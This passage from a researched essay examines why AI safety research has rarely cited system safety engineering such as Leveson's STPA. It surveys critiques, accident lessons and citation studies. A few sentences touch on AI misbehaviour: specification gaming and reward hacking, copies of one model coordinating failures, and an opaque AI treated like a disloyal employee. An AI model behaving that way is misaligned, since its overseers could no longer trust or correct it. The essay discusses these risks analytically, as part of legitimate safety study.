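Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had recommended Leveson's book to the alignment newsletter, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. He wanted researchers to write hundreds of pages specifying what an AI should do in each application and how much error to tolerate. The post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a belated reply to Achiam.

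The writer's former colleagues knew exactly what they were building. A sensor had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise below a given limit. Nobody could have written a specification like that for Jeff Bezos in 1994, because the cloud computing business he later ran had not been invented, and companies want AGI for the same kind of open-ended work. A list of prohibitions would not solve the problem either, because an AI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes. An AI that obeyed the spirit would need only one rule, "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably follows it.

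A second argument is that no safe test can reproduce a world in which millions of AGIs are already at work. A car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track could still fail in cold rain. The writer's colleagues had built a component for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere, conditions they could not test it in beforehand. It worked the first time because they understood it well enough to predict how it would behave there. Nobody understands AI models well enough to make that kind of prediction.

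The writer nevertheless regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, and hopes that people will eventually find a way to apply them to AGI. The disagreement with Achiam is mainly about whether anyone can do so now. The writer also criticizes AI companies, believing that they have neither the culture nor the time for such work and mostly don't want to do it.

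One commenter replied that Leveson's methods don't require a full specification, only a list of the unwanted outcomes and the states in which they become possible. If lightning must not strike a device, then "outside during a thunderstorm" is a state to design against. This answers the first argument well, because the list of unwanted outcomes can be short even when the useful actions are endless. It doesn't answer the second, because even after the analyst writes down that an agent must not send data outside the company, somebody still has to find a safeguard that holds in untested conditions.

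Researchers who work on AI control have a different doubt, which a commenter explained in another LessWrong discussion. Engineers can understand and test the many parts of an aeroplane, but the danger in AI may sit in one opaque component. The commenter compared protecting against it to protecting a company against a disloyal employee. The comparison is apt, but Mylius's example was also a disloyal-employee problem, and STPA still revealed the delayed shutdown. In the same discussion, someone estimated that a safety case for a very powerful but opaque AI could reduce the risk of disaster to perhaps 1–5%, and called that level horrifying.

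### Can a model be safe?

In January 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of risks from general-purpose AI. Thirty countries had backed it by nominating advisers. Dobbe (2025) replied within days in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. The experts had defined a "system" as AI models plus components such as filters and user interfaces. That leaves out the user, the employer and the work instructions, so an analyst who adopted the definition would not look for hazards there. Dobbe also thought the experts often confused safety with reliability. An accurate facial recognition system is reliable, but a government can use it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are unreliable, but flying is still safe because pilots get updates and train for surprises.

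Dobbe credited the report with describing system safety approaches, but noted that its summary and recommendations left them out. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that in many safety-critical settings people should use something simpler. This is sensible practical advice for a hospital or a railway, but the argument proves less than it seems to. If safety belongs to whole systems, then a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, yet Dobbe also writes that general-purpose AI systems are in some ways fundamentally unsafe. He bases this on their complexity, which is a separate argument.

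Jeffrey Snover put the point more consistently after a workshop on Leveson's methods at MIT in March 2026. Snover is a retired engineer who held senior technical posts at Microsoft and Google, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jeffrey Snover*. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, he argues that a hard disk is neither safe nor unsafe on its own. If it holds the only copy of a hospital's records, the system is unsafe, but if it holds one of many copies in several cities, the system may be fine. Likewise, he argues, it doesn't matter how clever an AI is if it can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog".

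Snover's principle works for products with narrow outputs. People who worry about loss of control have in mind an agent that writes code inside the company that trained it, before any customer has built a system around it. The principle can still apply there if the company is treated as the system, which is where Mylius draws the boundary. But the nature of the component then matters a great deal, because copies of one model might coordinate their failures. Disks do not, which is why engineers can build safe storage from bad ones.

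### Lessons from old disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, approached AI through the history of accidents. AUC, the area under a curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars. Joshua Kroll and Andrew Smart had earlier worked on the interviews in which 30 practitioners considered FMEA and STPA. They and their co-authors draw six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn:

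| Lesson | Earlier case | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Companies treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives override caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Constant hurry uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | An "AI race" with rapid product cycles |
| People suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
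| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters and guard models |
| Blame falls on the operator | Uber, Air France 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the liability |

The bank shows why an analysis alone isn't enough. Its risk department ran a test showing that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department changed the assumptions in its model instead of acting on the result, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company could treat an STPA the same way. Kroll and colleagues also doubt that appointing an official critic helps much, because people in experiments discount a devil's advocate who is only playing a part. The organisation has to decide in advance that certain warnings will be decisive. That would also deal with the blue team's problem in Mylius's scenario.

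Kroll and colleagues are less fair to AI safety researchers, whom they accuse of assuming that AI is so new that safety must be "reinvented from scratch". Their examples are Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, apparently *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. That paper did doubt that existing methods would be enough, but it also drew on the engineers' literature. Kroll and colleagues also decline to discuss risks from hypothetical future AI. A reader worried about those risks can still use most of the table, because the companies that would build such AI already exist.

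### Who is working with whom

Government researchers at AISI used Leveson's diagram of who controls whom as a starting point for risk modelling in 2024, according to the LessWrong essay that recommends applying Leveson's work to loss-of-control risk. The essay also warns that automating AI research could weaken oversight, because a company with fewer researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers, and a handful of people are easier to corrupt or fool than a large team.

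Leveson's own concern has been with complex engineered systems in general. In the slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) warned that software and autonomy were causing new kinds of losses in these systems that traditional analysis could not prevent.

By July 2026, system safety was part of an international research agenda. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "system safety assessment" as one of five topics under risk assessment. That topic gets less than a page, while the testing of AI systems gets about three.

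Progress may be slower inside AI organisations. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines described talks with several AI organisations. Each time, the engineer met "serious scepticism" about whether system safety applied, and a preference for the usual techniques of computer science. This is one person's experience, and the organisations may have had reasons that the post leaves out. The engineer's work suggests that safety engineers and AI researchers have more in common than they think. When writing requirements for an autonomous machine, the engineer's team had to treat it as a brilliant but stubborn child that would take every instruction in the most inconvenient way possible. AI researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, which includes reward hacking.

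The engineer also blamed safety professionals, saying that many assume their methods will carry over to AI unchanged and many refuse to accept that AI risk is a problem.

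## What citation studies show, and whether training explains it

The systems safety engineer who met scepticism at several AI organisations was describing personal experience, as were many of the others who have complained that the two fields ignore each other. Bibliometric studies, which count publications, citations or co-authors, can cover thousands of papers. None published so far seems to have counted how often AI safety researchers cite system safety, but several provide indirect evidence.

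### A field without agreed borders

Anyone who counts AI safety papers must first decide which papers qualify. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the field has no authoritative journal and that the main research repositories have no single category for it. ETO's staff therefore wrote their own definition and refined it by testing it on research articles.

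Institutional rankings in AI safety depend heavily on how the field is defined. ETO's *AI safety*, a table of English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, puts Carnegie Mellon first with 646 articles and Tsinghua University in Beijing second with 588. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) uses a much narrower definition. It analyses 608 papers published between 1995 and June 2025, found by searching the Scopus database for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts or keywords. Such a search mostly finds researchers who use the community's own name for its work. Louisville and Oxford share first place in this ranking with 25 papers each, and Tsinghua is not among the top 20 institutions. Roman Yampolskiy has 25 papers in the set, which probably account for all of Louisville's.

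The closest thing to a direct measure is the keyword "safety engineering", which appears on 52 of the 608 papers (8.55%) and is the sixth most common. Azmi and colleagues call these author keywords, but the database's indexers probably supplied some of them, since the list includes "article" and "human", which authors seldom choose. An indexer could attach "safety engineering" to almost any paper about making something safe, whatever its authors had read. Some safety engineers do call their work AI safety, though. The University of York, which trains safety engineers, has nine papers in the set, one more than MIT.

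### Papers that cite one another

Toner and Acharya (2022) studied actual citations in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, using CSET's Map of Science, which groups research papers that cite one another into clusters. They looked for clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They found 42 and, after reading titles and samples of papers, kept eight, which contained 15,197 papers. Three deal with robustness, two with interpretability, and three with reward learning, in which a machine infers from people what goal it should pursue.

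The cluster nearest to safety engineering covers testing and verifying machine learning systems. It has 781 papers, about 5% of the total. No cluster deals with hazard analysis or accidents, but the study's method made this almost inevitable. The keywords included some engineers' phrases, such as "safety margin", "fail-safe" and "graceful degradation", so the search could have found a cluster about aircraft or chemical plants. The rule that half of a cluster's papers must be about AI would then have removed it, however often AI researchers cited it. Toner and Acharya also took their keywords from three summaries of the field, including the 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues, which cites nothing by Leveson.

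They also came across a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, which they described in an appendix. It is the closest to the community that grew up around Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Its four most-cited works are Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec. This list is consistent with a literature by futurists, philosophers and AI researchers. It does not show that they ignored engineers, because a book like *Engineering a Safer World* would belong to a different cluster even if many of the 1,268 papers cited it. Counting the citations from this cluster to the clusters on accident research would show directly whether they did, and CSET's data could probably supply that count.

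### Similar problems, separate literatures

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after screening. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, which seems to contradict Dobbe's complaint that AI researchers had not learned the lessons of system safety.

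The two claims are compatible. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of the 383 papers but did not count what they cite. They observed that research on controlling agents under constraints resembles control theory and systems engineering. But people who want to stop machines from doing harm will study similar problems whether or not they have read each other's work. Yampolskiy and Fox, for example, worried about short circuits in an AI's hardware without citing any engineer who had analysed such failures.

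The resemblance is also strongest to a neighbouring branch of engineering. When the papers are sorted by the risk they address, the largest group deals with noisy data and outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh liken this kind of work to reliability engineering, but Leveson's central point is that reliability and safety are different. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out papers that were too specific to one application. This was reasonable in a general review, but it would exclude most hazard analyses, which normally study a particular system, such as a set of train doors.

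A 2020 bibliometric survey also focused on topics and growth. It found that publications had increased markedly since 2015 and stressed a severe lack of research on concrete policies.

### Who writes with whom

Two other projects studied co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how much AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. They used a list of 216 keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The keywords also determined the labels, so a paper that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, and an author who wrote only such papers counted as a pure safety author.

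Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, but the division is less sharp than this suggests because 51% of these authors had used keywords from both lists. The number of steps between two authors through shared co-authors is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller kept the network the same and assigned the labels at random.

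Their most striking claim is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the safety and ethics communities, but the table behind it counts authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and they still lie on 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, as in most sciences, and has little to do with safety or ethics.

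The other project, by doctoral students in the social sciences, mapped 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 with 1,815 authors. The students chose the papers by hand, aiming for what practitioners regard as the canon, and posted the results on LessWrong for criticism. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. People with several affiliations link much of this network. They make up under a tenth of all authors, but over 60% of the top quarter ranked by how often they lie on the paths between others. One commenter thought that adding papers from fellowship programmes would at least double the collection and might change the results.

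Both projects found that a few people account for most of the connections, but neither can show whether any of them are safety engineers. The conferences Roytburg and Miller studied cover machine learning, language processing, ethics and security. Their data exclude a safety engineer who publishes only at SAFECOMP, the conference on computer safety, and don't distinguish one who publishes at a machine learning conference from an alignment researcher. The doctoral students labelled authors by employer, so a safety engineer at OpenAI is recorded only as working at a company.

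### Three reference lists side by side

The early texts themselves are more informative. This table combines the reference counts for Yampolskiy and Fox's paper, MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*:

| Class | Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012 | *Groundwork*, 2014 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI | 7 (8%) | 3 (13%) | 108 (64%) |
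| Mathematics, logic and decision theory | 0 | 1 (4%) | 22 (13%) |
| Philosophy, ethics and futurism | 47 (53%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (1%) |
| The community's own work | 24 (27%) | 11 (48%) | 24 (14%) |
| Software verification and dependability | 3 (3%) | 6 (26%) | 6 (4%) |
| System safety and accident research | 0 | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Other | 8 (9%) | 0 | 8 (5%) |
| Total | 89 | 23 | 170 |

The largest class is different each time, but the system safety row is always empty or nearly empty. It contains one reference out of 282, Rushby's paper on the logic of safety cases, which barely qualifies. Even a generous count that included all the work on verification would reach only 16, or just under 6%. Two papers by safety-minded authors cite much more system safety work. At least five of the 54 references in Varshney and Alemzadeh's 2016 paper concern engineering safety or accidents, as do about 20 of the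 45 in Simon Mylius's 2025 paper applying STPA to an AI company.

Three texts are a very small sample. If none of n randomly chosen texts cites system safety, the share of all such texts that do cite it could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three texts that is 63%. Each of the three was also an attempt to define the field or set its agenda, so they were not a random choice. Other texts would have given a different impression. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems are prone to the kind of accident Charles Perrow described in *Normal Accidents*. Maas's reasons included the systems' complexity, their opacity, the speed of their interactions and the competitive race to build them. At least one writer on AI risk was therefore drawing on Perrow several years before Hendrycks and his co-authors cited him.

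A bigger count would not be very hard. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) scored 94 influential alignment papers by hand for their philosophical positions. If a random sample of 94 papers contained no citations of system safety, the upper limit would fall from 63% to about 3%.

### What people read and do not cite

A larger count would still miss much of what the community wrote. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, an alignment research site connected with LessWrong, and 707 papers from a preprint repository. In a survey from the same year, about half of the researchers said the forum was their main place for sharing work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out forum posts, and Roytburg and Miller left out both posts and preprints. *Concrete Problems*, itself a preprint, is the second most-cited work in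 CSET's cluster on AI risk but is not among Azmi and colleagues' 20 most-cited papers. The top paper on that list, about independent audits, has 104 citations.

These omissions probably make AI safety look closer to engineering than the early community was. Databases are more likely to include people who write for conferences and journals, as most of the safety engineers do. When Kirchner and colleagues sorted alignment research by its wording, they got five groups, none of them about safety engineering.

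Citations also don't reliably show what authors have read. A reference count can understate what they know, as it does for MIRI, whose staff had heard of Leveson's work, or overstate it, as it does for *Concrete Problems*, which cites a stray chapter on economic sociology. Some ideas, such as "defense in depth", are so common that authors feel no need to credit anyone. The doctoral students considered adding citations to their network but decided against it, partly because a citation can mean many different things.

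These errors are a serious problem when measuring small differences, but they matter less when the figure is one out of 282. Even if the authors had read several times as much system safety as they cited, it was a minor part of what they thought worth citing.

### Five explanations

The obvious explanation is training. Philosophers cite philosophers, and people who have never taken a course on hazard analysis don't cite books about it. There are at least four other possibilities, and they lead to different predictions:

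| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| People cite the fields they trained in | Authors with different training cite different literatures, even in the same year and on the same subject |
| Advanced AI seemed too unlike existing machines | Authors writing about superintelligence cite engineers less than authors writing about today's systems |
| There was no deployed system to analyse | Hazard analyses appear once there are products, but authors cite books on safety concepts earlier |
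| Journals, conferences and funders rewarded other work | Authors cite engineers where referees expect it, and the gap shrinks where nobody is refereeing |
| Newcomers read what their recruiters had read | The gap outlasts its original cause and narrows when somebody changes a reading list |

The two machine learning papers from 2016 are the best available test of whether training explains citation habits. AI researchers wrote *Concrete Problems*, while the other paper was by Varshney, a data scientist at IBM, and Alemzadeh, whose doctorate was on medical devices. Both groups wanted to make machine learning safer, and both worked partly in large technology companies. *Concrete Problems* has no references to engineering safety, but it would have about 16 if it cited the field at the same rate as Varshney and Alemzadeh's paper. Training predicts this difference, unlike most rival explanations.

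But Alemzadeh had also worked with Leveson, so the difference may be due as much to knowing Leveson as to Alemzadeh's degree. Varshney, who had not trained as a safety engineer, had already written about engineering safety without a coauthor, so an interest in the subject evidently didn't require that training.

A second comparison is clearer evidence against training as the explanation. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, which cites no system safety research, and five years later *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which does. Their training was the same, but they had a new co-author, Dan Hendrycks, and AI had advanced a good deal. Schulman and Steinhardt may have had nothing to do with those citations, but it is hard to see how their degrees could account for the change.

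### Was AI too different, or too far away?

MIRI's researchers saw advanced AI as a new kind of safety problem. If that belief had determined what they read, it should have put them off all the older literature, but about a quarter of the references in *Groundwork* are to work on software verification. A superintelligent machine is no more like a verified operating system than like a chemical plant, so the belief should have put them off software verification as much as safety engineering. Amodei and colleagues wrote about office robots and cited no safety engineers, while Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about human extinction and cited several, which is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing AI as a new problem explained the citations.

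MIRI drew on the mathematical part of safety-critical engineering, Yampolskiy and Fox on machine ethics, and Amodei and colleagues on statistics and econometrics. All three groups read outside their own field, but they mostly chose material that suited the skills they already had. It is more plausible that training shaped these choices than that it left the researchers ignorant of other fields. The effect of training is hard to separate from usefulness, though, because a mathematician trying to prove a theorem needs mathematics more than an engineering worksheet.

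The lack of a deployed system better explains why actual hazard analyses came late. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius notes that hazards can come from events and interactions in the system where people use a model. No such system existed for a superintelligent AI in 2012. Khlaaf and colleagues analysed Codex soon after OpenAI built it, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* discussed FMEA and STPA when millions of people were already using chatbots. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys work on STPA and proposes a version for systems that use machine learning.

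The timing suggests that a lack of products held this work back, but Mylius analysed an imaginary company, and Barrett and colleagues an imaginary intelligence agency. Somebody could have done the same in 2014. Surgical robots and cars with driver assistance were also in use by 2016, so researchers interested in existing machines had something to study. The lack of products explains the missing worksheets much better than the missing references, since researchers can cite a book without having a product to analyse.

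### Referees and reading lists

Referees probably affected some papers. Yampolskiy and Fox published in *Topoi*, where a philosopher reviewing the paper would have been more likely to ask about Kant than about fault trees. But *Groundwork* appeared on MIRI's own website and *Concrete Problems* as a preprint, so neither needed a referee's approval, and they cite hardly more work on system safety than Yampolskiy and Fox do. Referees may still have had some influence, since an author may write a preprint with a future conference in mind.

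By 2020 the organisers of a workshop at a large AI conference were asking for such work. According to the University of York's *SafeAI 2020 AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, they wanted to know what safety engineering considerations are needed to develop safe interaction between humans and machines. Colin Paterson was due to present work on assurance arguments, the reasoning that goes into a safety case. A workshop usually counts for less in an academic career than the main conference, and this one came too late to influence the three early texts, but it does show that safety engineers had somewhere to address AI researchers. Funders are harder to judge because nobody seems to have compared the funding they offered for hazard analysis with the funding they offered for theory or machine learning experiments.

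Self-copying recruitment cannot explain how the gap began, because in 2000 there was no field to recruit for. It does explain why the gap could last after hundreds of people with different backgrounds joined the first researchers. The study lists from MIRI and Leike left out safety engineering, and at least one alignment researcher found Leveson's book through a later course that included it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* shows how one accessible paper can introduce researchers to a literature. It draws on a 2022 study, apparently the one by Rismani and colleagues, to discuss whether FMEA and STPA suit AI.

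Personal recommendations probably had a similar effect, as when Gerwin Klein recommended Rushby's paper and Joshua Achiam recommended Leveson's book. But MIRI had also heard that experts valued Leveson's work, and in that case it was not enough.

The evidence supports a modest version of the training explanation. The early researchers' training probably influenced which outside literatures they found useful, and their acquaintances influenced which ones they heard about. Reading lists then passed these choices on. The case for training rests mainly on one pair of papers from 2016, where training is confounded with Alemzadeh's connection to Leveson. This evidence does not show that training was the main cause, and it gives no reason to think that using the engineers' work required an engineering background.
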